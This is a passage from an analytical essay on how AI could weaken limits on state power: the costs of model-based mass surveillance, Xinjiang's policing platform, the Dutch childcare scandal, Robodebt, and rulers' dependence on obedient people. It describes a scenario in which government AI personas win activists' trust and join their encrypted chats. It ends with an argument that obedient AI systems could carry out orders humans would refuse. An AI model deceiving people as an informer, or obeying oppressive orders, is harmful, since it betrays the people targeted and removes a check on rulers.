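| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | $0.0012 | $7 million |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | $0.03 | $175 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 / $25 | $0.11 | $657 million |

The companies have since released more capable models, and the cost of surveillance is proportional to the price of the model used. It would be several times higher if the model reasoned at length about each person, and lower if people now talk less. IFLScience's *The Quiet Crisis* reports that people speak 338 fewer words a day with each passing year. If that has continued since 2018, they speak about a fifth fewer words in 2026. A state could also save money by using the cheapest model for everyone and an expensive one only for the 1% who looked most interesting. At the prices in the table, that would cost about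 $14 million a year.

However, a computer has to turn speech into text before a language model can read it. At 150 words a minute, 13,000 words take 87 minutes to say. In 2025 OpenAI charged about $0.003 a minute for its cheaper transcription model, so transcribing everyone's speech would cost around $1.5 billion a year, more than it would cost to have any of the three models read the text. A government could probably do it for less by running a free speech-recognition model on its own computers.

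Recording all this speech would be the hardest part. Nearly everyone would need a working microphone nearby all day, and people with something to hide could leave their phones at home. Written messages are easier to collect because they pass through companies' computers, but a government can't read encrypted ones without getting into a phone or persuading someone in the conversation to share them. The NSA was limited in 2013 by how much it could interpret, but a state that wanted to know everything its people said in 2026 would again be limited by how much it could collect.

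Monitoring people with a model may be cheap, but it is not necessarily accurate. If a model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police in a country of 16 million people would have 16,000 daily false alarms to deal with.

### How the Xinjiang platform flags people

In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that is home to more than 11 million Uyghurs, the police have tried to combine the four steps in one system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The best account of how it works comes from Human Rights Watch, which obtained the app that officers used with it. The security firm Cure53 took the app apart, and Human Rights Watch published the results in 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The version they studied dates from around the end of 2017. It worked roughly as follows:

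1. Checkpoints record people's identity cards, faces and phones, and cameras read their number plates. Other data include electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials also visit homes and enter details such as a person's blood type, religious practice and travel abroad.
2. The platform links these records to individuals through their identity numbers, so that it can connect a person with a phone, a car and relatives.
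3. It compares the records with a set of rules. It may flag someone who uses a phone registered to another person, uses an unusual amount of electricity or leaves her home area without permission.
4. It sends the case to a local officer's phone as a task.
5. The officer questions the person and may search her phone for any of 51 suspicious internet tools, which include WhatsApp and software for getting around censorship.
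6. The officer enters the answers in the app and reports whether the person needs further investigation. The police may then restrict her movements or detain her.

Many of the rules that Human Rights Watch found were simple conditions. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, an officer had to find out why. A computer from the 1990s could have applied such a rule, so the platform's reach came mainly from the amount of data it linked. The app also listed 36 types of people who needed attention. Some of the warning signs, such as avoiding the neighbours or often using the back door, could be mere eccentricity.

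According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and criminally detained another 706. The Chinese government said the camps were vocational centres that protected people from extremism.

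The system also needed a lot of human labour. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 advertisements for police and security jobs in Xinjiang in about a year from the summer of 2016. The government also sent over a million officials to stay with families, where they could see who prayed and question the children. Computers did most of the work of linking records, but people still collected much of the information and did nearly all of the work of acting on it. The platform therefore resembled Qin China's system of making households watch one another more than its reputation suggests.

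AI agents could now do much more of the interpreting, for example by reading a family's messages instead of checking its electricity bill. Some officials seem interested. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. The request is evidence of a plan, but it doesn't show that a working system exists.

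*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the Xinjiang platform with five systems from other countries, including police facial-recognition vans in Britain and Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States. Some features appeared in both democracies and autocracies, such as the use of administrative data for policing and staff who did not follow the rules meant to keep humans in charge. Centralised systems often escaped formal oversight because they belonged to the police or the army. When a system was split between many organisations, it was hard to say who was accountable for it, which is much like Arendt's rule by nobody. Sania and colleagues chose six systems with enough public documents to study, so their comparison can't show how common these features are.

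### Whether surveillance works as control

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides the best-known evidence that AI helps autocrats. They combined news reports of unrest in China with records of local government purchases, and found that police forces bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. People protest more in good weather, so the economists used the weather to test whether the technology worked. In places that had already bought more of it, good weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

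This is fairly strong evidence that facial recognition reduces protest, because the police do not control the weather. But local governments that buy cameras may also hire more officers or censor more news, and the data would miss any unrest that newspapers did not report. The study measures unrest in the streets, and people can stop protesting without changing their opinions or the way they live.

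Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who would never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a dictator who doesn't know who his opponents are has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example by paying for schools and clinics. Once he can identify his opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this on Chinese counties in the 2000s, when the police were introducing a national digital surveillance network. As surveillance grew, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods.

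Targeted repression may, however, benefit harmless eccentrics. Xenophon's Hiero feared everyone, but a ruler with better information could leave people with odd religious views alone if they weren't plotting against him, unless he objected to the views themselves. Arendt also doubted that every regime would use information to choose its victims carefully. She wrote that in the last stage of totalitarian rule, the police picked people at random or to fill a quota, so staying out of politics no longer protected anyone. A regime that wants everyone to be afraid may have little use for accurate information about them.

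Surveillance can also provoke the resistance it is meant to prevent. The political scientists Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski studied secret-police records from communist Poland and found that communities with more secret police organised more protests in the 1980s. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) reanalysed their data from Upper Silesia and again found that surveillance increased group protests but decreased individual resistance, measured indirectly through refusals to work on Saturdays. Both analyses relied on the police's recruitment of priests, who then recruited other informers, so a place could have more surveillance for reasons unrelated to how rebellious it was.

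Hager and Krakowski think the surveillance made people angry and gave them a reason to show which side they were on. When everybody knows there are informers, protesting in a crowd might also be safer than refusing work alone. The fall in individual resistance may matter more for variety in how people live than the rise in protests, because someone with an unusual way of life often has no crowd to join.

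Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel found a similar split in Saudi Arabia, where the government imprisoned well-known people for what they wrote online. For *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), they analysed more than 300 million tweets. Those imprisoned wrote less criticism afterwards, but their followers wrote more, including calls for regime change.

Two American studies looked at people who had much less to fear. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that far fewer people read Wikipedia articles about terrorism after Snowden's revelations in June 2013, although reading them was legal. In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government monitors what people do online, then asked participants whether they would comment on a Facebook post about US air strikes. Among those who saw the reminder, people who thought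 most Americans disagreed with them were less willing to speak up, especially if they considered the surveillance justified.

Stoycheff's result suggests that state surveillance can strengthen the social pressure Mill described, because people who know they are being watched pay more attention to what the majority thinks. But she asked people, in a single session, what they would do. Penney measured what people actually read, but other events in 2013 may have affected their reading, and he could not tell whether they lost interest in terrorism or looked it up elsewhere.

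This evidence supports the third premise more strongly for protest than for private life. Facial recognition seems to make protests rarer, at least in China, and people who feel watched say and read fewer things that might get them into trouble. None of these studies followed a population under AI surveillance long enough to see whether people's beliefs and habits became more alike. The Polish result may also not apply to surveillance by machines, because Poles had good reason to be furious that a priest was informing on them, while people get used to cameras, as Londoners have.

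### The United States since 2025

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department had launched "Catch and Revoke", in which staff would use AI to help review the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with terrorists after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. From June the department also told applicants for student visas to make their social media profiles public. In August it said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, about 4,000 because the students had broken the law and 200 to 300 for supporting terrorism.

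It is unclear how much AI contributed to these decisions. At a trial in July 2025, an immigration official testified that his analysts had checked more than 5,000 names of people connected with campus protests, most of them from Canary Mission, a private website that lists critics of Israel. The analysts wrote between 100 and 200 reports. In this case volunteers collected much of the information, as neighbours did for the Spanish Inquisition, and human analysts interpreted it.

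In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025), computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian objects to such reviews even if the AI is accurate. A system that predicts behaviour puts a person in a class of similar people and assumes she will behave as they do on average. Someone who posts the same slogan as a violent group, but for peaceful reasons, would be put in the wrong class. The objection is strongest against systems that score people by a few traits. A language model given ten years of her posts could detect the difference, but only by using far more information about her.

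The government also began to link records that its agencies had kept apart. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then sought medical and financial information that people had given to other agencies on the understanding that it would stay private. In August the tax authority gave ICE about 47,000 addresses, after ICE had requested information on more than a million people.

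The courts disagreed about how far this data sharing could go. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In November a federal judge suspended the tax authority's policy of sharing addresses because it probably broke tax confidentiality law. Another judge barred ICE in August from using Medicaid health-insurance data from 20 states, but in December allowed it to receive basic details such as addresses.

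A federal district judge in Massachusetts ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation because of their pro-Palestinian views. He held that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same right to free speech as citizens. His ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and it did not forbid the government from reading public posts, with or without AI.

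Agencies can also buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't apply to data anyone can buy. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to close this gap, but the Senate did not. In August 2026, James Ball described bulk data purchases by federal agencies as entirely legal. Using a discount code or logging in once with a social media account can be enough to link an anonymous account to a name and perhaps a home address.

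Ball also imagines how the government might collect what it can't buy. In his scenario, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that post ordinary content for several months, win the trust of local activists and join their encrypted chat groups. This has not happened as far as anyone knows, but he argues that all the technology already exists. Encryption would not protect the activists, because they would be sending their messages to an informer.

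American law gives little protection against informers. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect someone who confides in a person he wrongly trusts. The informer in that case was one man, and recruiting him took effort. If courts applied the same rule to AI personas, the government could legally place an informer in every chat group in the country.

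## Bureaucracy with and without human discretion

Most of the offices that affect people's lives are outside the police and do work such as paying grants, issuing permits and collecting taxes. Whether AI weakens the limits on their power depends largely on discretion, which is an official's room to judge how, or whether, a rule applies to a particular case. An official with discretion can make an exception for someone whose circumstances the form doesn't cover, but can also refuse someone because he dislikes her accent.

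### Why offices treat people alike

In Weber's account, bureaucratic officials apply calculable rules "without regard for persons", and they do this better the more completely they keep love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their work. Businesses want such officials because they need to know in advance what an office will decide. Citizens of a mass democracy want them too, because they demand equality before the law and hate privilege.

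Equal treatment doesn't satisfy everyone, however. Weber noted that people without property often want the state to even out their chances in life, which it can't do by treating a landlord and his tenant alike. When the public gets angry about one person's case, it wants justice for that person, even if that means breaking the rule.

Weber considered it decisive that every act of a modern office has reasons behind it that people can debate. Either the case falls under a rule, or the official has weighed ends against means, so someone who objects to the decision can attack the reason for it. Weber did not think officials were machines, and he reported that people angrily rejected the idea of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops a verdict out at the bottom.

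Max Weber saw that a bureaucracy is easy to take over. A vassal was loyal to his lord, but officials keep working for whoever controls the top posts, so an office that treats everyone alike can still serve a bad ruler. An occupying army only has to replace the people in charge. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to find that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on much as before.

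### How people became legible

To apply the same rule to everyone, officials need facts about people that they can compare. The political scientist James C. Scott uses the word "legibility" for the degree to which a state can identify, count and compare its people and their activities. In an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which draws on his book *Seeing Like a State*, he gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names tell local people where the road goes, but several other towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance driver needs to be told "Route 77".

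Surnames made people easier for officials to identify, as numbers did for roads. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. In 1427 the government of Florence tried to record the name, age, wealth and land of everyone it ruled. A third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, so surnames were most common where the state was strongest. The survey failed, largely because Tuscans guessed its purpose and were slow to cooperate. Later states made surnames compulsory and imposed land registers, maps and standard measures. Local elites had often kept the old measures confusing to keep officials out.

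Counting things can also change them. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which let an assessor estimate a house's size by walking around it. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says their health suffered for more than a century.

His best-known example is forestry. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to count only the timber that their rulers could sell, and ignored the plants that villagers used for food, fodder and medicine. They then replanted forests with a single species in straight rows, which made the trees easier to count and cut. For nearly a century the new forests produced plenty of cheap wood. But without undergrowth and dead trees the soil wore out, and disease and storms did more damage to trees that were all the same age.

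The foresters simplified the forest first in their records and then on the ground. A state can keep simplified records of its people without making them alike, and everyone who receives a pension benefits from such records. People, unlike trees, can also resist, as the Tuscans did. Scott's examples therefore don't prove that a state that counts people will make them alike. They do show that officials who know only a few facts about people may reorganise everything else around those facts, and may not notice the damage for a long time.

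### From the counter to the computer

The state kept some local knowledge because its officials met the people they dealt with. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of officials such as welfare workers and police officers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A parliament may grant benefits to people who can't find work, but an official decides whether a particular applicant has tried to find it.

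*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to this discretion as Dutch agencies adopted computers. Its first case is the office for student grants.

| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Until the mid-1960s | Gradually, and formally from 1986 | Emerging from the late 1990s |
| Who handles an application | An official who often knows the student | A clerk who types in the form | Nobody, unless the student objects |
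| Who has discretion | The official and his superior | Mostly the people who write the rules and software | The designers of the system |

The old officials sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They also gave one girl less than a boy would have received because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department refused a student he had seen arriving by car. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and after 1986 the computer produced decisions without them.

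Speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine, even if a sign had been missing. At first the notice left out the collection agency's phone number because the agency didn't want drivers to call.

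The girl who could sew would have been better off if a computer had decided her case. Research that Bovens and Zouridis cite also found that decisions followed the law more closely when software supported them fully. Most mistakes happened where the software covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it too much. Keeping an official involved may therefore give applicants neither the accuracy of full automation nor the benefit of human judgment, if the official still signs the decisions but has stopped thinking about the cases.

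Discretion moved to the programmers and legal staff, who had to decide what vague words in the law meant. An administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the rules on students' travel costs. A designer who misreads a rule harms everyone it covers, many more people than an official would harm by making the same mistake at the counter. The designers decided a student's case years earlier, without knowing that she existed, though to her this may look like rule by nobody. Bovens and Zouridis warned that such decisions could be arbitrary because they were too rigid to take account of individual circumstances.

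They limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way. Ordinary software needs "if this, then that" rules, and much of what a teacher or a social worker does can't be written as such rules.

### What very capable AI would change

AI that can exercise judgment would remove this barrier. Bullock and colleagues examine how artificial general intelligence would affect individual decisions, the structure of agencies and democratic control over them.

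Bullock and colleagues expect AI agents to become the default for individual decisions, with officials supervising fleets of them. One danger is what they call perfect enforcement. Many laws are bearable only because nobody enforces them fully. American drivers, for example, often roll through a stop sign when the crossing is empty, which is illegal but seldom leads to a fine. Tesla's driving software had learned the habit from human drivers, and Tesla recalled the software over it in 2022. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, since strict enforcement might push legislators to repair bad laws. That is plausible for stop signs, because most voters drive, but a rule that burdens only a small sect could stay in force for decades.

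An agency could become a single AI system that copies itself for each task, or it could keep the separate offices Weber described and put an AI agent in each. Either design might carry out the decisions of elected politicians more faithfully than human staff do. But Bullock and colleagues expect very few people to end up making the decisions unless people deliberately build in ways to share control. Nobody can punish an AI for misconduct, and if many agencies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once.

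Citizens might check automated government offices through "digital twins", AI agents that model their preferences and speak or vote for them. A government could learn far more from these twins about what people want than from an election every four years. Bullock and colleagues describe much more modest experiments, which predict preferences from short profiles or simulate simple ballots. If twins did work, the check would depend on the same technology as the offices, and whoever could tamper with the twins could change what the government believed its citizens wanted.

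### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

One of the best-known disasters of automated administration happened in the Netherlands. The state paid parents a childcare benefit in advance, and they had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If a parent could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove payment of the last €200 of their share could owe the full €10,000.

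Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that in 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a system that scored applications by their risk of being wrong, which it used to choose whom to check. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that people without it received higher scores. The system adjusted itself using earlier cases. Applications with high scores went to an official, who was not told why the score was high.

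Heikkila's Politico article *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that Dutch authorities penalised families on mere suspicion and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty, often families with low incomes or from ethnic minorities. One mother, Chermaine Leysner, was sent a letter demanding that she repay all the childcare benefit she had received since 2008. According to Heikkila, the ordeal took nine years of her life, and she suffered from depression and separated from her children's father.

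But Leysner's letter came in 2012, a year before the scoring system began, so the system can't have selected her. Fraud teams also picked out families without using it. In 2014 one team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency.

Appeals failed mainly because the courts agreed with the tax authority. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required parents to repay everything. The authority also denied ordinary payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis recommended hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when the result would be plainly unjust. The Dutch benefits law had no such clause for these cases until 2020.

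The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and later recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. This number may be much too high. Seven sources in an investigation by the newspaper NRC said that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The count also leaves out children, some of whom the authorities took into care. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm to one victim's children, as three members of parliament note in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

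The scoring system made the scandal more discriminatory, but the repayment demands were ruinous because of a rule that human officials and judges applied for years. If the tax authority had chosen families by lottery, fewer of them would have been foreign, but the chosen families would still have had to repay everything.

Other countries' systems use nationality too. According to Fortune (2024), Amnesty found that a Danish algorithm used it to look for people who had moved abroad while still claiming benefits, and 90% of the cases it opened turned out not to be fraud. Whether that is a bad result depends on how many cases a random check would have found and on what an investigation does to an innocent person. Nine false alarms in ten may be tolerable if the office only asks for a copy of a lease, but in the Netherlands a family could lose its home because of a false alarm.

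### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme needed no AI. From 2015, the welfare agency compared the income people had reported to it with the tax office's records. The agency paid benefits fortnightly, but the tax records often gave only an annual total. If someone didn't explain a difference, or no longer had the payslips to do so, the software divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

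This works for someone with a steady wage. But suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job. (These amounts are invented.) For the other 13 fortnights she had no income and correctly claimed a benefit of A$500, which would have fallen by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. The software would then calculate a debt of 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

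The people most at risk were therefore those with irregular work, such as casual workers and students with summer jobs. The formula assumed steady work, so it harmed them without any official having to dislike them.

Australia had matched such records since the 1990s, but staff used to look into a discrepancy before raising a debt, often by asking the employer. After dropping this step, the agency went from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

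Appeals could succeed, but they didn't stop the scheme. People had to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. From 2017 some members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings at a higher level, where its defeat would have been public, so each one helped only the person who appealed. It gave up the argument in November 2019, when Deanna Amato took the case to the Federal Court. A royal commission under the judge Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

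Ministers had expected the scheme to save more than a billion dollars. A better program might have detected that the woman's income came from half a year's work, but the agency wanted the savings, so it had little reason to look for one.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department developed its own fraud-detection system, Smart Check, to decide which benefit applications needed investigation. The city wanted the system to avoid the mistakes of the national scandal. Sania and colleagues report that in testing, Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch or who had non-Western nationalities.

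The journalists Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun followed the project for *MIT Technology Review* in 2025. The developers reduced the model's bias by giving different weights to the cases used to train it. But when the city tried the model on real applicants, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often than others.

The city ended the trial, and officials cited results showing that Smart Check performed worse than the existing process, in which caseworkers chose whom to investigate. If they had not measured both, they would have had little evidence against a system the city had already paid for.

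### When nobody can switch it off

Sania and colleagues compare six systems, of which only Smart Check was formally shut down by officials. The other five are the police systems in Xinjiang, Britain and the United States, the Moscow metro's face-payment system, and Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify targets in Gaza. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, but nobody has confirmed this.

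Two of these systems went unchecked because their operators were so powerful. Moscow introduced face payment to modernise the metro, and by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Russia's law on biometric data exempts law enforcement. The Israeli army said that analysts reviewed Lavender's targets, but journalists reported that some spent only 20 seconds on each one, to check that the target was a man.

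No one has effective control of Flock's number-plate cameras because responsibility for them is split among so many customers. Businesses, residents' associations and police in more than 6,000 American cities use them, and each customer owns what its cameras record. Police officers have to give a reason for each search, but many write something too vague for an auditor to check. Private owners can pass recordings to the police informally, which gets around state laws on sharing, and the company can't detect misuse by its customers. A city council can end its own contract, but no one can shut down the whole network.

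Spreading AI administration among many organisations therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for it. Sania and colleagues looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left the study of features that prevent them for later work, so they can't say whether centralised or scattered systems are worse overall. They also found that the harm did not depend on advanced models.

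### Whether AI could make room for difference

Most of these failures came from crude systems, which suggests that better ones might take individual circumstances into account. An office uses a form with five boxes because no official has time to read everyone's life story, but an AI agent does. It could read a letter in dialect, follow a work history with nine employers, or understand that three unrelated friends share a home and a budget. This would weaken the motive of convenience that Tocqueville saw behind uniform rules.

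Scott's history includes an example of technology making uniformity unnecessary. Burma, Indonesia and Malaysia never adopted permanent surnames, and their governments now use newer methods to identify people. A state that can identify people without surnames has less reason to impose them.

In a modern case described by Bullock and colleagues, American tax authorities audit many people who claim a credit for low-paid workers, because these returns are simple enough for rule-based software to check. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A more capable system could identify the reason for a small discrepancy in a mother's return and spare her an audit. It could also check the complicated returns of rich people, which the simple software can't.

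AI might also make exceptions more fairly than officials do. The grants officer who made allowances for a student he liked would not have done so for every student in the same position, but a model could make the same exception for all of them. *Digital discretion*, a review of research on computers and street-level officials, suggests that moving discretion into software can strengthen ethical and democratic values, though it can weaken professional and relational ones.

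This is a serious argument against the idea that automation necessarily makes people alike, but it concerns what AI could do. None of the agencies described here used a capable model to find reasons for exceptions, and an agency that did would still have to settle some questions itself.

The effect of AI on a bureaucracy depends partly on who sets its aim. Schneier on Security describes an American health programme from 2025 that pays companies for using AI to reject requests for treatment it considers wasteful. The same technology could speed up the approval of treatments that patients need. A model that reads an unusual applicant's whole file would be good at finding reasons to help her or to refuse her. With such a model and the same savings target, Robodebt's managers might have found debts that were harder to disprove.

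People also need to be able to contest the reasons for a decision. The woman with the invented debt could win by showing that she had no income in March. If a model refuses her after weighing 4,000 details of her life, she may not know which of them to dispute. The model can write an explanation, but Bullock and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how faithfully a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. An appeals body could partly solve this by judging only the stated reasons and cancelling any decision they don't justify. Decisions would then still need reasons that people can debate, as Weber described, even if nobody understood the model.

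Some people will still want to deal with a human. Victims of the Dutch scandal can claim extra compensation through a government website and may get an offer within a month, or they can tell their story to a foundation, which takes about three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four out of five choose the foundation. The foundation completes about 300 cases a month and would need at least 675 to meet the government's deadline. These parents have unusually good reasons to distrust a government computer, so other applicants may prefer the faster route.

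The hardest problem with letting an AI grant exceptions is that people may no longer be able to stay unclassified. The French tax assessor counted windows from outside and never learned how the family prayed. A form with five boxes also leaves out the rest of a person's life, which may protect someone with unusual habits. To receive an exception from an AI that considers her whole situation, she has to reveal that situation, perhaps including her illness, her debts and whom she lives with. This information lets the office be more tolerant of her differences, but the office will still have the record if a less tolerant government takes over.

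An agency could offer a short form to anyone willing to accept the ordinary rule and ask only those who wanted an exception to open their files. This would protect privacy as long as many people chose the short form and the agency was not allowed to hold that choice against them. But poor people would often need an exception more, so they would reveal more. And if nearly everyone else shared their files for convenience, the few who refused would stand out, much as people in Xinjiang did when they avoided their neighbours.

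## Rulers' need for people who obey

A less tolerant government that inherited such records would still need officials and police officers to act on them, and some might refuse. Several political thinkers have believed that this dependence limits every ruler, even one whom no law restrains. If AI can do the work of officials and police officers, the limit may disappear.

### Why rulers need willing people

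Étienne de La Boétie, a French writer who became a judge, argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that rulers depend on the people who obey them. Liberty Fund's *Étienne de la Boétie, “The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude”* dates the work to about 1552–53 and notes that it was too radical to appear in his lifetime. La Boétie wondered how one man, often weak and cowardly, could keep a million people in subjection. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he wrote, so the people themselves must supply the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. He argued that they could bring the tyrant down without fighting if they stopped serving him, and that he would then fall like a statue without its pedestal.

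La Boétie also explained why people go on serving a tyrant. The tyrant listens to five or six men, who share in what he steals. Six hundred people profit under these six, and six thousand under the six hundred, governing provinces or handling money. Below them are perhaps millions who each gain a little. The tyrant therefore has to keep only a handful of people loyal himself, and they manage the rest. But he can't be sure that even this handful will stay loyal. La Boétie claimed that more Roman emperors had been killed by their guards than had been saved by them.

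The Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion in 1741. He argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so every government rests "on opinion only". A Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards like men, through their beliefs. They might believe that his rule benefited them, or that he had a right to it.

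*David Hume*, a synopsis of Hume's political essays, explains that he considered fear a secondary reason people obey rulers because it depends on opinion. A ruler can't frighten an army by himself. Each soldier fears the ruler because he expects the other soldiers to obey. A soldier who would happily join a mutiny may therefore fire on a crowd if he thinks he would be the only one to refuse.

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill applied the argument to officials. He wrote that the tsar could send any of his officials to Siberia but could not govern without them or against their will. They had a "tacit veto" on every decree because they could fail to carry it out. An official who does this needs less courage than a soldier who refuses to shoot, because he can hide his refusal behind an excuse such as a lost file.

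Mill cited the tacit veto of the tsar's officials as a warning against a bureaucracy so powerful that nobody could reform it. Officials who could block a cruel decree could also block one that freed the serfs. The veto protects people only if the officials are kinder than the ruler or too lazy to carry out cruel orders.

### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

Three crises at the end of the Cold War show when this dependence restrains rulers. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled thousands of police officers, soldiers and members of factory militias, and a militia commander had announced in the local newspaper that his men would defend socialism with weapons if necessary. Some militia members stayed away. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the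 city. The acting head of the district party, Helmut Hackenberg, called Berlin for instructions. When he received no clear answer in time, he had the police hold back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Nobody knows whether the men in Leipzig would have fired, because no one clearly ordered them to. Officials at several levels avoided making the decision themselves, which is close to what Mill described. East Germany's leaders also knew that the Soviet Union would not send troops to help them.

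In August 1991, a group including the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and, on 19 August, sent tanks into Moscow. Formally, they controlled every armed force in the country. But commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit and of the airborne troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, was inside and thousands of his supporters had gathered around it. Three civilians died in the streets on the second night. On 21 August the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

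Conscience was probably not the only reason. An officer who thought the plotters would lose had a good reason not to kill people for them, and each sign of hesitation made them more likely to lose. This is the opinion of interest that Hume described.

In Beijing in 1989, enough soldiers obeyed for the government to clear Tiananmen Square by force. After the government declared martial law on 20 May, crowds blocked the first troops sent to remove the protesters from the square. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The leadership replaced him and brought in troops from other parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, the army shot its way into the city, killing hundreds of people at least. Xu's own army was among the units that fired. The army reportedly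 found afterwards that 1,400 soldiers had thrown away their weapons and run.

China's rulers needed only a small share of the country's roughly three million soldiers to obey. Suppose a ruler can turn to ten units, and each has a 90% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one obeys. Refusal works much better when it spreads, as it did in Moscow, where officers knew that other officers were hesitating. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, held the army together long enough to keep refusal from spreading.

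Three famous cases can't show how often soldiers refuse orders, and people remember refusals partly because obedience is so common. All three also involved large crowds in capitals and major cities. A policeman who would not fire on his neighbours may be willing to harass an unpopular sect, and the government in Xinjiang found over a million officials to stay in people's homes. Rulers' need for willing people therefore protects majorities better than unusual individuals, with whom the police rarely sympathise.

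### How AI could replace willing people

Recent writers on AI have turned this history into an argument, which has five steps:

1. A ruler can do only what enough soldiers, police officers and officials will carry out.
2. Some of them will refuse, delay or desert if an order is bad enough, and rulers hold back because they can't tell how many.
3. AI systems and robots will be able to do these people's work.
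4. The systems will obey whoever controls them.
5. Rulers will install them before anyone can prevent it.

If all five are true, a ruler could carry out orders that hardly any human being would obey.

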